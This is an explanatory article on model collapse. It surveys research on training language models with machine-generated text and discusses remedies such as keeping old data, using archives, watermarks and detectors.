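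Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the 1% bias and keeps the expected variance constant. The variance of any single run still shrinks to zero eventually, because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. For example, a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise leaves 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of the original variance.

Rare facts can disappear from text in a similar way. If one page in a million mentions a fact, a random sample of a million pages has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact won't learn it, and neither will later models trained only on that model's output.

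### The experiment that made model collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse, the degradation of models trained on other models' output, with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data. They also proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples drawn from the previous fit, its variance shrinks to zero. Their proof uses the variance estimate that divides by one less than the sample size.

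The researchers' main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. They first trained the model further on the real articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

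The researchers tested each generation of the model on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, where a lower score means better predictions. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. In the runs without any original text, the later models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each round of training included a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor.

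Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a flawed but recognisable paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models produced less varied text, which tended to be what the first model was likely to write, but they also introduced errors that the first model would almost never have made.

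Parts of the design probably made the decline faster than it would be in practice. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out rare wording. They also kept the dataset the same size and discarded all or most of the human text after the first round.

### Why keeping the old data changes the result

In the bell-curve example, much less variance is lost if each new curve is fitted to the 100 real measurements and every batch drawn since. In round k, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data, and the expected variance falls by 1%/k². The losses are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on, which add up to about 1.6% even if the process never stops. After 100 rounds, 98.4% of the variance is left, compared with 37% when the old data are discarded.

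Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression, in which a model learns how strongly each of d inputs affects an outcome. Each round adds T examples, whose outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from real outcomes, and later ones also learn from outcomes that earlier models generated. If each round's data replace the last, the expected error after n rounds is

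error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, it is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Its terms are squared because the batch from round i is 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as far as it would if the batch were the only data, and the error is the square of that shift. With a noise variance of 1, ten inputs and 111 examples per round, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if each new batch replaces the earlier data. If the earlier data are kept, the error stays below 0.165 regardless of the number of rounds.

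Having more data explains only part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a case in which every round uses a larger dataset, but one that consists entirely of new synthetic data:

| Training data in each round | Error after 100 rounds, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| New synthetic data, always the same amount | 100 times |
| New synthetic data, as much as if all rounds had been kept | 5.2 times |
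| All real and synthetic data so far | 1.6 times |

In the middle row, the error grows slowly but without limit. Including the original data keeps the error bounded, even though they make up only 1% of the total by round 100.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, later models got worse, and by the eighth round a model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the team added the new stories to the old ones instead, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether models can preserve a set of texts, not whether human text has some special property.

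In an experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the data protected rare details less well. The average error grew slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. A model's average score can therefore look acceptable while unusual cases disappear from its output.

In practice, developers are closer to keeping old data than to replacing it. Old web pages and archives remain available, and Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. But no developer can increase the amount of training forever. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a case in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size selection. It compared this with replacing all the earlier data and with training on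 all the accumulated data, in three settings including language-model fine-tuning. Models collapsed when the data was replaced, remained stable when they trained on all of it, and declined gradually when they trained on a fixed-size selection. Gradual decline is probably the most realistic of the three outcomes, and a developer could slow it by selecting more of the older text.

### How much harm a small share can do

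A different result seems to contradict these. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their proof also uses linear regression. With unlimited data, a model that can't tell real examples from synthetic ones learns a weighted average of the two relationships:

learned = (1 − p) × real + p × synthetic

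Here p is the synthetic share. The learned relationship is off by p times the gap between real and synthetic, so in the simplest case

lasting error = p² × (gap)²

More data of the same mixture can't remove this error, a result Dohmatob and colleagues call strong collapse. But when synthetic data makes up 1% of the mixture, the error is only one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. At 24%, the share of web pages with AI text, it is about 6% of that error. Whether the error is noticeable depends on how large the model's other errors are.

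The result also applies to more than AI output. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data that differ from the data used to test the model, which would include outdated pages and human spam, so the web has always contained some. A language model has an advantage over a regression because it can learn that different kinds of page continue in different ways. This ability may not remove the problem, since Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2 on children's stories confirmed their theory. They also found that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, though they may harm very large ones less.

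Neither this proof nor the one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues allows for new human text arriving in every round. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied that case. Each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything so far. Under fairly general assumptions, the distance between the model and the true distribution after t rounds is at most of the order of

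t^(−min(r, α))

Here α is the share of real data in each round, and r measures how fast the method learns from clean data. The distance goes to zero for any fixed share of real data above zero, but this can be very slow when the share is small. If r is 0.5, halving the guaranteed distance takes four times as many rounds when well over half of the new data are real, 16 times as many when a quarter are, and 1,024 times as many when a tenth are. These figures come from an upper limit on the distance, so actual models may improve faster.

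*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed share of real data does not prevent collapse. This need not conflict with the result of Wang and colleagues, because they also keep all the earlier data.

Wang and colleagues also show that if the real data are always biased in the same way, the models approach the biased distribution instead of the true one. New human writing therefore protects later models only as far as it is a good sample of what they should learn, and the real data include any errors that people keep repeating.

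### Eight meanings of model collapse

Researchers can disagree about whether a model has collapsed in the same experiment because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 studies and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in average error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size or without limit. Four define it by the model's output, which must lose nearly all its variety, lose or blend whole categories, lose rare cases or contain things that never occur in real data. The last defines it as a change in how much a model gains from more data. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a retitled version of *Position* for 2026.

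In one of the studies, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues described the same pattern as avoiding collapse because the increase had ended. The *Nature* experiment can be disputed in the same way. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of an earlier version, the error leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

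Their other objection is that many alarming results come from unrealistic conditions. Developers use more data and computing power for each new generation, improve their filters, and can still train on older text. In *Comments on Shumailov et al*, Schaeffer reports that rerunning the bell-curve experiment with the old data kept avoided the collapse. Schaeffer also co-wrote the Gerstgrasser and Kazdan papers, so the three are not independent. But anyone can check the proof, and Wang and colleagues, at another university, also found that models can keep improving on mixed data.

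Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take if every round of training replaced the data. For a model that only counts how often each item occurs, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. Since there are roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing a collapse.

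Models can still lose rare facts even if total collapse is unlikely. A fact that appears once in the data has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round of replacement, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they accept that models will lose some rare cases and say that nobody knows how many or how fast. The evidence supports both conclusions. The loss of rare cases deserves more attention because ordinary tests could easily miss it. It may mostly affect small languages, minority groups and obscure subjects.

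### Why developers train on synthetic text deliberately

Developers also generate training text on purpose. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes synthetic data as an increasingly important part of post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model that already predicts text to follow instructions and solve problems. This practice suggests that machine-written text does not always make models worse.

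Selection explains much of the benefit. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem 30% of the time. In ten independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one correct solution. If a program can recognise the correct solutions, the developer can train the next model on only those, and that model learns to solve such problems reliably. The new information comes from the checking program, which had no equivalent in the collapse experiments.

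Developers can also have a strong model write training text for a weaker one, or request text on subjects that human authors have neglected. The training data may still become less varied, because filtering a model's answers cannot add a second method if the model always uses the same one.

Machine-written text on the web has also gone through some selection, since people often ask a chatbot again when they dislike an answer. But most of them judge how well a text reads rather than whether it is true. A machine-written Wikipedia article resembles verified synthetic data if an editor has compared it with its sources. Otherwise, it is closer to the raw output in the collapse experiments, though it may also contain facts that the model found through a web search.

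### What is special about Wikipedia and scientific papers

Wikipedia and the scientific literature are tiny compared with the web, so they can't supply much of the variety in a trillion-token dataset. They matter more for what models learn about the world. If a developer gives Wikipedia extra weight, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, any unsupported claims in it get the same extra weight.

Developers and researchers also use Wikipedia as a standard for good human writing. OpenAI included it among the examples of good text when it trained a filter for GPT-3's web data, and Shumailov and colleagues used it to represent real data. If Wikipedia contains more chatbot prose, a filter trained on it will let more of that prose through, and models that sound like chatbots will score better on tests based on it.

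Papers also report things that no model could have known, such as the result of a new experiment. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that models are capable because of information that people put on the web without the models' help, and asked what would drive progress if people stopped creating such knowledge. When a chatbot polishes the report of a real trial, the wording becomes more uniform but the measurements are still new, whereas a report of an invented trial in the same style contains no real measurements.

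Excluding papers from training data because they show signs of AI assistance would do more harm than good. Most new biomedical papers show such signs, so later models would miss most recent findings in the field. The filter would also disproportionately remove work by researchers who write in a second language. Developers would lose much less by discarding new Wikipedia articles that appear to be AI-generated, because encyclopedia articles aren't supposed to contain new findings and their sources are still available.

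### Archives, labels, watermarks and detection

The simplest remedy is to keep text from before November 2022. Shumailov and colleagues warned that training new models may become harder without access to such text, which would favour companies that collected it early. Public archives reduce this advantage. The pre-2023 Common Crawl text that Mohri and colleagues sampled contains 240 trillion tokens, and Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading laboratories already have such collections.

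For text published before language models were widely used, the date is good evidence that a person wrote it, and storing the text costs little. This older text has its own flaws, including the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" and thousands of bot-written articles. Its main drawback is that it contains nothing about later events or discoveries. A developer can use it to preserve rare facts and varied writing, but still needs recent sources.

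Labels could cover recent text if authors and AI companies recorded where it came from. Shumailov and colleagues propose that companies coordinate to share this information. But authors rarely disclose that they used AI, even when journals require it. Developers also couldn't tell from a label of origin whether the text is accurate. A record of who compared each claim with its source would be more useful, and Wikipedia's edit histories could store one.

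A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company builds into its model's choice of words, so that a program with the right key can recognise the output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) mentions watermarks among the proposed ways to filter synthetic data. They could work well for unedited text from companies that take part. Companies can't add them to text that already exists, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Rewriting or translating the text can also weaken the pattern.

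Detectors can filter out machine-written text without cooperation from the people who publish it. Suppose 24% of the pages in a crawl are machine-written, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging almost no human-written pages. Removing the flagged pages would cut the machine-written share to about 6%. Under the simple formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, the lasting error would fall by 94% if the missed pages are no worse than the others. Missing a fifth of the machine-written pages matters much less here than it would when accusing a single author of using AI. But the detector would have to be updated as new models appear, and running a good one on billions of pages is expensive.

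Scoring whole collections takes less work. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied a collection's vocabulary is, how quickly its rare phrases thin out, and how much the text's predictability scores vary between several small language models. It then calculates how far these three measurements lie from those of human text written before language models spread. Legal documents and computer code are naturally repetitive, so each field needs its own comparison text, which is another use for old archives.

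In one small test, training on contaminated text did not reduce accuracy, so the test could not show whether removing that text would help. Removing uncontaminated text as well risked making the model worse. A developer who is unsure whether a collection is contaminated may therefore do better to give it less weight in training than to delete it, and to focus on checking the facts in the most important sources.
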